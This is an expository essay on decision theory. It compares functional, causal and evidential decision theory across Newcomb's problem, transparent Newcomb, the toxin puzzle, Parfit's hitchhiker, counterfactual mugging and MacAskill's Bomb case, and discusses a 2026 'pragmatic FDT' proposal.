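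MacAskill's next objection is that no sharp line separates a statistical pattern from a prediction. A physical condition might tend to make people one-box and also, through some blind mechanism, put money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case, as it recommends smoking in the lesion case. But the mechanism could be replaced with a person who examines people for the condition and puts in the money when she finds it. She seems to be a predictor if she understands what the condition does, but it's hard to say whether she is one if she is only following instructions she doesn't understand. MacAskill imagines a long series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds very implausible.

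Demski answers that every decision theory has sudden switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse their order. Another commenter compares this with a traveller who changes hotels when the price of one rises slightly above the price of the other. These switches are harmless because the options are worth almost the same when the agent switches. An FDT agent's switch would be equally harmless if she treated the connection as uncertain. Suppose she assigns probability *w* to the predictor's model following her reasoning, and thinks that otherwise the contents of the box are unrelated to it. One-boxing then gains her *w* × 1,000,000 dollars in expectation and costs her 1,000, so she switches when *w* reaches 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. MacAskill's objection still applies if she knows every physical detail and FDT implies that the connection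 is absent in one case and fully present in the next.

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes something different from ours if the sign means the same abroad, but the same thing in different notation if a minus sign there marks a positive number. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm each calculator runs depends on how people read the display, and not just on the physical device. The same would be true of an agent and a perfect simulation of her. If we interpret freely enough, even part of the American economy might count as running her decision procedure, and an FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

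Demski calls this a big challenge for FDT and says a successful theory must avoid the consequence about the economy. But he thinks we need facts about algorithms anyway, because if a creature suffers as a result of the computation its brain performs, there must be a fact about which computation that is. This reply will persuade only people who already think of minds as computations, and even they need an account of when two computations are the same.

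### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

Even if everyone agreed on which processes run the agent's algorithm, FDT would require her to suppose that the algorithm outputs something it does not. An algorithm is a mathematical function, so this is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his published referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz says that there are no good models for such suppositions. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this view, if the algorithm in fact outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing implies both that the box is empty and that it contains a million.

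Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would probably become incoherent, because she would remain certain of the basic facts of arithmetic while supposing something that they rule out. It is also unclear whether the algorithm's answers to other problems would change if it gave a different answer to Newcomb's problem. If they would, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

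His example of a son deciding whether to have children shows that the supposition can extend to the father's earlier choice. The son knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so that the same function determines both choices. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might not have had any, and the son might not exist. FDT therefore recommends that the son have children and be miserable, even though nobody has predicted anything.

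Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is not mathematically impossible, since some agents do choose the act. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "The agent's algorithm" can mean the particular function she in fact uses, or whatever function she uses, which might have been a different one. On the second reading, she only has to imagine having a different algorithm. The predictor would then have found that algorithm when he examined her, so she still one-boxes. The lesion would have been the same, so she still smokes. Kocurek, who supports CDT himself, thinks this reading suits most people, because they don't know exactly what procedure they use.

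The first reading is harder to avoid for an agent who is certain which function she uses. Kocurek's examples include a decision theorist who is sure she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended, and an artificial agent that can read its own source code. He thinks the problem can be solved even in these cases. He answers the worry about incoherent probabilities by saying that an agent who supposes something impossible may be using words such as "not" and "and" with a different meaning. A theorist can still describe the agent's beliefs with the ordinary rules of probability, as long as the theorist's own words keep their usual meaning. Kocurek does not claim that this settles which impossible suppositions the agent should take seriously.

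Demski argued that CDT has the same problem, because physics can be written as mathematics, so imagining a different physical event also means imagining a mathematical falsehood. He later withdrew this argument. Another of his comparisons is stronger. CDT takes the causal structure of a situation as given, but an agent has to learn that structure. A robot that plays many rounds against an exact copy of itself might more easily conclude that it controls both players than discover that they run on separate computers.

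In June 2026, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog renewed this criticism in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A predictor's model will rarely be identical to the agent's procedure, so FDT needs a rule for whether the model's output would have been different if the procedure's had been. One could use the probability of each model output given the procedure's output. But then the agent would refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because a procedure that outputs smoking is evidence of the lesion. To avoid this, one could count only correlations with other algorithms and ignore bodily conditions. Bentham's Bulldog then imagines a harmless lesion and an algorithm that scans people for it. When the algorithm finds the lesion, it damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's decision is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so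 she again refrains from smoking, although her decision has no more effect on her health than before.

### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, proposed in July 2026, relies on whether an agent can find a correspondence between her decision process and something else in the world, and can gain by acting on it, rather than on whether two algorithms are really the same. Two processes correspond if we can relabel the inputs and outputs of one so that its answers match the other's. Two calculators whose outputs differ only in the minus sign therefore correspond, regardless of what the sign means in another country. The correspondence can also be partial. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, for example, it's enough to know that both players will cooperate or both will defect.

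A pragmatic FDT agent goes through four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere that are likely to correspond to her own decision process.
3. For each candidate, she finds the decision rule that would be best if her adopting it also determined what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world takes no notice of her rule.
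4. If one of these rules has a higher expected value than the act from the first step, she adopts the best of them. If none does, she follows CDT.

In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent suspects that the predictor simulates her, a CDT agent who thinks the opaque box is empty expects to get 1,000 dollars by taking both boxes. If the pragmatic agent is 90 percent sure that the predictor simulates her, one-boxing is worth 900,000 dollars to her, so she takes one box.

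The second step is the difficult one, and the proposal includes a range of tests for it. An exact copy or a faithful simulation hardly needs checking. The same program run on two machines will give the same output unless a fault or a difference in hardware interferes. Different programs may also give the same output, as two sorting methods do when they put the same list in the same order. People may correspond only in a narrow respect, such as how negotiators from one culture respond to a very low offer. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can give it many different inputs and look hard for one where its answer differs from hers. If she finds none, she can provisionally assume that its answers match hers over the range she tested.

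The chooser should check the record of anyone who claims to be a predictor, if possible with randomised trials. For example, an experimenter could pick half the Scottish visitors at random and persuade them to take both boxes before the predictor sees them. If he goes by nationality, he will fill their boxes anyway and his accuracy will fall sharply. If he models how they reason, his predictions will change with their plans. Someone who only reads faces might also pass this trial. In a stricter one, each visitor would hear an argument after the predictor had filled the box, and he would be told beforehand which argument it would be. The chooser should examine a claim to see the future much more closely than a claim to read intentions.

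The proposal then applies the procedure to increasingly capable predictors.

- Against a predictor who uses nationality, or a gene that matches people's choices 99.9 percent of the time, she takes both boxes. Nothing suggests that her nationality or her genes would have been different if she had decided differently.
- Against a perceptive person with a good gut feeling, she would like to convey that she will one-box only if he is sharp enough to notice. This is hard to convey, so she usually takes both boxes, and he predicts it.
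- Against a full simulator she takes one box, and so does the simulation.
- If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality, and leaves with 1,001,000 dollars.

The recommendation changes twice along this series, so the proposal accepts MacAskill's claim that there are sudden switches. It denies that they are a fault, because each one happens where a correspondence that she can use appears or changes.

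The verdict about the perceptive person doesn't fit the third step very well. If there is even a 1 percent chance that his gut feeling follows her final decision, one-boxing gains her 10,000 dollars in expectation and costs 1,000. She should take both boxes only if she is nearly certain that he senses her first inclination rather than her final decision. Perhaps the second step is meant to exclude such unlikely correspondences, since it concerns likely ones, but then the weighting in the third step matters less.

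The proposal concedes that FDT in its original form relied on impossible suppositions and on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms. It also drops the idea that there is one right answer for every agent in a given situation. An agent may find a real correspondence too hard to discover, and one who discovers it can reasonably choose differently from one who doesn't. She also can't assume that she will always find a correspondence if it exists, because someone could design a case in which it exists only if she fails to find it. She must also be able to carry out the rule she chooses. For example, Parfit's hitchhiker may be unable to look trustworthy at will, but may be able to become willing to pay by dwelling on gratitude.

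This procedure answers much of the complaint that FDT gives no definite advice. In the scanning algorithm case, the agent would look for evidence that the scan's result varies with how she decides, find none, and smoke. The procedure will not persuade a causal theorist who thinks that the predictor's model, however similar to the agent, finished running yesterday. In the third step, the agent assumes that her rule determines what the other process does, and CDT denies this for a prediction already made.

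### Prediction by simulation

Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a simulation may give even a CDT agent a reason to take one box. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. A predictor who reliably foresees the choice must therefore run a simulation detailed enough to count as a copy of her. The copy deliberates as she does, so while deliberating she can't be sure that she isn't the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

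Cooper and colleagues work out the value of this possibility. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts a million dollars in the box. If she is the real participant, it costs her 1,000 dollars. With a probability of one half for each, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars. One-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

The argument can also work for a less accurate predictor. Suppose he tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. He is right 75 percent of the time. The probability that she is the simulation is controversial for the same reason as the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. Some philosophers would keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between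 the real agent and the simulation, which gives 1/4. Others would divide the expected number of simulations, 1/2, by the expected number of agents, real and simulated, 3/2, which gives 1/3. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second, so a CDT agent can one-box without settling the dispute.

Neal, who recommends taking both boxes against a realistic predictor, uses the same reasoning to argue that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. He thinks nearly perfect prediction is possible only by simulating a participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious if consciousness depends on how a mind functions rather than what it is made of. In that case, he recommends taking one box. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations to improve his prediction, Neal finds that choosing at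 random may be best.

These recommendations depend on what the simulated agent cares about. She will never open the box, and she may cease to exist as soon as she has chosen, so the million matters to her only if she wants the real participant to have it. Cooper and colleagues build this into their model by giving the agent a single utility function, which depends on how the whole problem ends. An agent who cares only about what happens to *her*, whichever of the two she is, takes both boxes however likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation. Taking both gains her 1,000 dollars if she is real, and neither choice gains her anything if she is the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's post makes this point about another case and adds that people plausibly do have such selfish values.

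The simulated agent's reason also differs from FDT's. In the argument from simulation, she affects either the prediction or the money the real participant takes, and she doesn't know which. An FDT agent treats the output of her procedure as determining both. An agent who might be the simulation can't be sure that her act has no effect on the prediction, so she can't be sure that she faces a Newcomb problem. Neal acknowledges that some people will think such a case breaks the rules.

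Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction that functions as she does, even if nobody literally simulates her. They prove that in a wide range of problems, suitable beliefs about which copy she is can reconcile CDT with the policy she would have chosen in advance. But in some problems where the prediction jumps abruptly as her policy changes, no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work. The suggestion also does little to help the team lead. Her colleague's guess about what would appeal to her reproduces very little of her thinking, so she has hardly any reason to suspect that she is the person he is imagining.

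## Predictions of what an agent would do, and predictions she is shown

To choose a pitch, the team lead's colleague only had to guess how she would respond to each of several, not foresee whether she would sign. She heard just one of them. Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act that the agent then performs, so anyone can check the forecast afterwards. People also form expectations about what an agent intends, or what she would do in a situation that may never arise, and these are harder to check. In many such cases EDT and CDT recommend the same act, although they recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem.

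### Predicting an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, detects whether she has the intention. If she does, she will be paid by ten in the morning, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin.

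The money is harder to earn than it looks. She can't plan to form the intention at night and drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. She will also have no reason to drink in the afternoon, because the billionaire will already have paid or not paid. The contract rules out a promise to a friend, which helped the job candidate, and it also rules out hypnotists and hired killers.

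Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than a command that the agent could simply give herself at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. He concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, any more than they can believe whatever they want.

The scanner's reading is, in the broad sense, a prediction of the act, because people usually do what they intend. But if she changes her mind overnight, it can be right about her intention and wrong about the act. By the afternoon she has seen her bank balance. Drinking then gains her nothing under CDT, and under EDT it gives her no new evidence about the scan. Even if she hadn't looked at her account, she would probably remember what she had intended at midnight, which would screen off her act from the reading. Kavka's agent thinks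 of Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier recipients won if and only if they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that there were no earlier recipients, or, in a variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers.

FDT recommends drinking if the agent can foresee her own actions and the scanner detects what she foresees. At midnight she works out what she will decide in the afternoon, so the same reasoning determines both the intention and the act. If the illness is as bad for her as losing 10,000 dollars, drinking leaves her 990,000 dollars better off than not intending to drink. David Gauthier also thought she should drink, arguing that a rational agent considers only the acts that are compatible with an intention she had good reason to form.

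Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with a fallible lie detector, and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70 to 80 percent for both true and false statements. Suppose the detector judges 75 percent of each kind correctly. An agent who says she intends to drink, and means it, expects 750,000 dollars, or 740,000 after subtracting 10,000 for the illness. An agent who says so without meaning it expects 250,000. So someone who can't form the intention can expect to gain by bluffing, though she would do much better if she could form it.

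### Predicting what the agent would do on arrival

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also judges whether an agent is sincere. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent is dying in the desert, and the driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

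If the driver leaves her behind, the agent never reaches a cash machine, and nothing she does can show whether the driver judged her correctly. The driver's accuracy therefore has to be measured against the agent's *policy*, a rule that says what she does in each situation she might observe. If the driver is right 99 percent of the time about people with either policy, the expected losses are:

- An agent who would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars.
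- An agent who would not pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars.

Being willing to pay is the better policy as long as the driver's accuracy is above 0.50025.

But under both CDT and EDT, an agent who has reached the city should keep her money, because her choice is now between losing 1,000 dollars and losing nothing. For a CDT agent, paying now cannot cause a rescue that is already over. An EDT agent would pay if paying were evidence that the driver had trusted her, but she already knows that because she is in the city. Both agents can foresee this reasoning while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. Both would sign a binding contract to pay if someone offered them one before the driver decided.

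FDT recommends paying, because the driver's judgement depends on how the agent's procedure would respond to arriving.

### Paying after losing a coin toss

The hitchhiker who pays owes her life to being the kind of person who does. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent who pays has had no such benefit. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells her that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for 100 dollars because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her 10,000 dollars, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of the arrangement, and she will never meet Omega again.

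Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying only loses her 100 dollars. Omega asks everyone who gets tails, so her willingness to pay has gained her nothing and isn't why Omega asked her. CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing, while an agent who chooses by the policy's expected value before the toss pays.

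One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gave an everyday version of the problem. A company sells 100-dollar tickets for a 10,000-dollar prize and reaches the agent's house with only two tickets left, one of them the winner. She is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and he asks for his 100 dollars back. Another commenter thought she owed him the money, since the ticket was worth 5,000 dollars when he bought it. Bob's guess that she would repay him is an implicit prediction of the kind that Omega announces. But she has reasons to repay Bob that don't apply to Omega, since she will see him again and wants him to do the same for her next time. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone he thought wouldn't have paid for a losing ticket.

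Other commenters imagined a rival, "No-mega", who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × 4,950 dollars and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × 10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Someone who pays because of what the policy was worth in advance can't simply dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up. She has set aside the fact that the coin landed tails, and she would need a reason to set aside that fact but not the fact that she met Omega. She may also have no idea what probability she would have given to meeting either of them.

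*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives a general argument for choosing policies. It compares an agent who chooses a policy with one who chooses an act after observing. The first agent can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as the second would. She loses nothing if that policy is best, and does better if it isn't. The second agent can't always imitate the first. The argument is sound if "better" means better on average over everything that might have happened. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can accept that and say that, after tails, she no longer cares about the average.

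### Keeping a secret

Nobody has to announce a prediction for the value of a policy to matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows this with a card game that it considers equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. (The rules also penalise Bob for inaccuracy, so he states what he really believes.)

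When Alice has a low card, she is tempted to show it, because Bob's *p* then falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob can work out that a hidden card is high, so his *p* is 1 and she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. This costs her 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's *p* is always one half, and she loses 25 cents every game. Never showing a card is therefore the better policy, although with a low card it costs her 25 cents that she could have kept by showing it.

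When Alice hides her card, Bob's inference about it depends on what he thinks she would have done with a low one. That is an implicit prediction of what she would do in a situation that may not have arisen. An applicant who always mentions her good references is in Alice's position, since an employer who knows her habits will draw a conclusion when she doesn't mention one. If she expects to deal with the same employer again, CDT also recognises her reputation as a reason for discretion. But in a single game, a CDT agent who already holds the low card shows it.

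*Embedded Agency* points out that the updateless approach, which tells an agent to do whatever her earlier self would have committed to, makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Alice can easily list the situations she might face, because there are only two cards, but the team lead could hardly have planned a response to every pitch a colleague might invent.

### Showing the agent the prediction

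The hitchhiker knows what the driver predicted because she is in the city. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are glass, so the agent can tell from their contents what the predictor predicted. If both boxes are full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

Some descriptions of this problem are inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent will take that box alone. An agent who likes to prove people wrong takes both boxes if she sees that the second one is full, and only the second one if she sees that it is empty. She does the opposite of whatever he predicts, so no predictor can both predict her act accurately and show her the prediction, however much he knows about her.

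The difficulty disappears if the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw the box in one specified state. In the usual version, he fills the box if and only if he predicts that she would take it alone *if she saw it full*. The table shows what happens under each of her four possible policies. The middle column covers a predictor who tries to forecast her act, and the last column covers one who correctly forecasts her response to a full box.

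| Her policy | Forecasts of her act that would come true | Result if he forecasts her response to a full box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, whatever she sees | Only "one box" | Box full, she gets 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | Only "both boxes" | Box empty, she gets 1,000 |
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | Either | Box full, she gets 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | Neither | Box empty, she gets 0 |

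The contrarian in the last row no longer makes the predictor wrong. He foresees that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so he leaves it out. She then takes only the empty box, but he made no forecast about what she would do on seeing an empty box.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why this works. A causal graph represents a situation as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and the arrows may not form a loop. A *mechanised* graph gives each variable a companion that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The companion of the agent's act is her decision rule, which is the same as her policy if she makes only one decision. In transparent Newcomb the arrows run as follows:

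1. The agent's decision rule influences the mechanism that produces the prediction.
2. That mechanism produces the prediction.
3. The prediction influences her act, because she sees the box.
4. Her decision rule also influences her act.
5. The prediction and the act together determine her payoff.

No arrow in the graph leads back to an earlier variable. If the predictor forecast the act itself, the graph would need arrows in both directions between the act and the prediction, which would form a loop. MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the agent's decision rule. They add that the problem goes beyond causation, because even the purely statistical claim that the predictor is right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers can't be true of contrarians.

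The graph also shows where the theories part. When the boxes are opaque, an EDT agent's act is evidence of her decision rule, and her rule is evidence of the prediction. When she can see the million, she already knows the prediction, so this chain of evidence has nothing to add. An FDT agent, in MacDermott and colleagues' account, imagines changing her decision rule and calculates the results without taking into account what she has seen. They call this *updatelessness*. Any of the theories can have it, which gives six combinations:

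| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT, taking observations into account | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An FDT agent takes one box in transparent Newcomb because FDT is updateless, not because of the theory's unusual account of what depends on an agent's procedure. A causal theorist who evaluated policies before looking at the boxes would do the same. She would still defect against a copy of herself, because she thinks changing her own policy would not change the copy's.

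If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full can expect about 11,000 dollars. An agent who has committed to leaving the thousand if she sees the million can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars, since she can still take the thousand if the second box is empty. CDT and EDT agents would both make this commitment if they had the chance.

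Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knew she would be wearing one, she would face the ordinary problem, which she values at $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box. They find it alarming that an agent should expect to be worse off for learning something true.

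Yudkowsky and Soares also note that transparent Newcomb has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem. In each case, somebody provides a benefit worth a million if and only if he or she predicts that the agent would then give up a thousand. Yet many people who think the hitchhiker should pay would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording influences people, or that failing to pay a rescuer seems like a betrayal. If betrayal explains the difference, the comparison gives FDT little support, because guilt gives even a CDT agent a reason to pay the driver, as in Frank's theory, whereas people don't feel guilty about taking both boxes.

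### Forecasts that allow for the response

A forecast of how many people will do something can be right even if everyone has heard it and reacts to it. Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, argued this in 1954. Suppose people are less inclined to vote when they expect a high turnout, because their own votes seem to matter less, and that if newspapers publish a forecast *f*, the turnout is 0.9 − 0.6*f*. A forecast of 90 percent then produces a turnout of 36 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent produces 60 percent. To find a forecast that stays correct once published, the forecaster can solve *f* = 0.9 − 0.6*f*, which gives *f* = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, or 56.25 percent.

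Such a number exists whenever the response is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in turnout. A forecast of 0 can't be higher than the turnout it produces, and a forecast of 100 percent can't be lower, so forecast and turnout must be equal somewhere in that range. This argument doesn't apply to the contrarian in front of the glass boxes, because she has only two acts and jumps from one to the other. If she responded with a probability instead, for example by one-boxing with probability 1 − *f* when told that her probability of one-boxing was *f*, a forecast of one half would be right. But this forecast wouldn't help a predictor who has to decide whether to fill the box.

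The forecaster must also know how people will respond. With the turnout formula above, he could find an accurate forecast by trial and error, publishing each observed turnout as the next forecast. Starting at 90 percent, he would get 36, then 68.4, then about 49, and the figures would settle around 56. This works because each error is smaller than the last and in the opposite direction. If turnout changed by more than the forecast did, the errors would grow.

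There may be more than one forecast that would come true if announced. Suppose a club has 100 members. Thirty attend every meeting, 20 never attend, and 50 come only if they expect more than half the members to be there. If the secretary forecasts that 30 people will come, 30 come. If she forecasts 80, 80 come. A secretary who wants high attendance will therefore forecast 80.

A predictor can steer a single agent in the same way. In the third row of the table of policies, the agent takes one box if she sees the million and both boxes if she doesn't. A predictor who only has to forecast her act will be right whether he fills the box or leaves it empty, so he can choose whether she gets a million or a thousand. His accuracy therefore doesn't show that he only foresaw what she was going to do. If a friend says "I know you'll come", and the agent would have stayed at home had he said he knew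 she wouldn't, his correct prediction is partly an instruction. A predictor who must forecast her response to the full box can't choose her payoff in this way.

### The note in the box

If an agent should follow the policy that would have been best in advance, she must sometimes do things that are plainly bad for her. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with MacAskill's case, Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent. If he predicted that she would take the right box, he put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise he left it empty. He left a note saying that he predicted she would take the right box. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The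 agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the 100 dollars. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if her procedure outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, and there will be no bomb. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation breaks a principle that any plausible theory must respect, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: when an agent is certain what state she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. He adds that one could write a similar principle for near certainty, in case someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

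Demski answered in the comments that the agent described in the case hardly ever exists. People who would take the left box find a bomb there once in a trillion trillion times. If an agent values her life at *v* dollars, a policy of taking the left box costs her *v* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars in expectation, while a policy of taking the right box costs her 100 dollars, so the left box is better unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compared the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that it was a bad bet.

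The comparison leaves out the fact that the agent in front of the bomb has not lost anything yet and can still avoid the bomb by paying 100 dollars. The gambler has already lost his money, so it makes no difference whether he still approves of the bet. Demski's argument shows that the agent should have wanted to be someone who takes the left box. It would show that she should take it now only if the value of a policy in advance also determined which act is right afterwards, which MacAskill denies.

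An updateless agent judges acts by their value in advance, but she still uses what she learns, except where somebody else's prediction of how she would use it has already affected what she can expect. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, has now tasted both, and prefers hummus. He says avocado is the better choice by her earlier beliefs, so judging by those beliefs would seem to mean ignoring what she has learned. Demski replies that the best policy by those beliefs is to order whichever she turns out to like, so she orders hummus.

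Another commenter asked what the simulated agent saw. If the predictor simulated her in front of a left box with no bomb, the simulation would have taken that box, which is free, and the predictor would have left it empty. A real agent who sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake. He never predicted how she would respond to a bomb, so her response has no connection with his prediction, and an updateless agent takes the right box, as other agents do. FDT gives its alarming advice to take the left box only if the predictor simulated her looking at the bomb and the note.

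### Predictors as players

The 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A *straight* predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do and does nothing in response that she can see. A *counterfactual* predictor forecasts what she would do in a situation that may turn out not to be real. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem is straight, while those in Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb are counterfactual.

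A straight prediction can leave an agent uninformed about the options she rejects. In the blog post *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, a time traveller offers her a game in which she may toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. Having seen the future, he tells her that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. If she tosses, she can be confident of losing a dollar. But if she decides not to toss, his prediction doesn't cover her coin, because it is only about tosses that actually happen. As far as she knows, her coin might have landed heads. He would have to be a counterfactual predictor to tell her how it would have landed.

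The predictor in Bomb must also be counterfactual if his note is to give the agent any information. A straight predictor has to simulate the situation she will actually face, including the note, so he must write the note before running the simulation, when he doesn't yet know whether he will plant a bomb. A counterfactual predictor can show the simulated agent a note that mentions a bomb, see the response, and then decide whether to leave a real note and a real bomb.

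According to the 2026 argument, someone who acts on forecasts of this kind is in effect another player in a game. One can always describe his behaviour as the best reply, given some set of aims, to what he expects. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Proposers make fairer offers because they predict that the other player would reject a greedy one. If the prediction is correct and the offer is fair, the rejection never happens.

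Bomb can become a story about extortion in the same way. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand 100 dollars to release them. If the company refuses to pay, it loses its data, but the criminal has wasted his effort and attracted the police. He therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay, and almost never attacks one that would refuse. If he misjudges such a company once in a trillion trillion times, it loses its data in that rare case, but its policy of refusing keeps criminals away the rest of the time.

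This makes FDT's verdict much less strange, but partly by changing the case. The criminal has something to lose if the company refuses, while MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no stated aims. A real company also has other reasons to refuse that CDT takes into account, since other criminals may hear about it. MacAskill excluded such reasons by making the agent the last person in the universe.

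Treating the predictor as a player doesn't settle which choice is rational either. Game theorists usually require each move to be the best one when the player makes it. By that standard, the company should pay once it has lost its files, just as Mary cheats once Peter has trusted her. Demski likewise says that FDT recommends the strategy with the highest expected value over the whole game, while CDT requires the strategy to be the best one from every point the player might reach. The 2026 proposal accepts that the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge the policy or the move.

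MacAskill thinks we can keep both judgements if we apply CDT to people as well as to acts. It can be best to be someone who keeps her promises to drivers, even if keeping this one is the wrong act. Demski objects that CDT then recommends its own replacement, because agents who follow CDT or EDT would choose to follow FDT for many future problems, whereas agents who follow FDT would keep it. MacAskill replies that the best theory to follow depends on what the world is like, and that any other theory would be better to follow in a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want her future self to reason differently.

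## Choosing when unsure whether one is being predicted

The hitchhiker has talked to her driver, and the agent in Bomb has read a note, so both know that somebody has predicted what they would do. Nobody has told the team lead about a prediction. Her colleague's guess may have affected what she gets out of the project, but she may have no reason to think so, and a decision theory can only use what she believes.

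### Losing to an unknown predictor

Suppose an attendant explains Newcomb's two boxes to a visitor but doesn't mention the predictor, and the visitor doesn't suspect there is one. Like the agent who believed a coin toss had determined what was in the opaque box, she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

Her choice was still rational in the sense decision theorists usually mean, because it was the best one given what she believed about the situation. She would have taken both boxes even if she had rechecked her arithmetic or switched to another decision theory.

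Someone might criticise her beliefs instead. If she didn't bother to read a large sign about the predictor on the door, she was careless, but she made that mistake before the choice, and it would be a mistake under any decision theory. If nothing in the room hinted at a predictor, she did nothing wrong.

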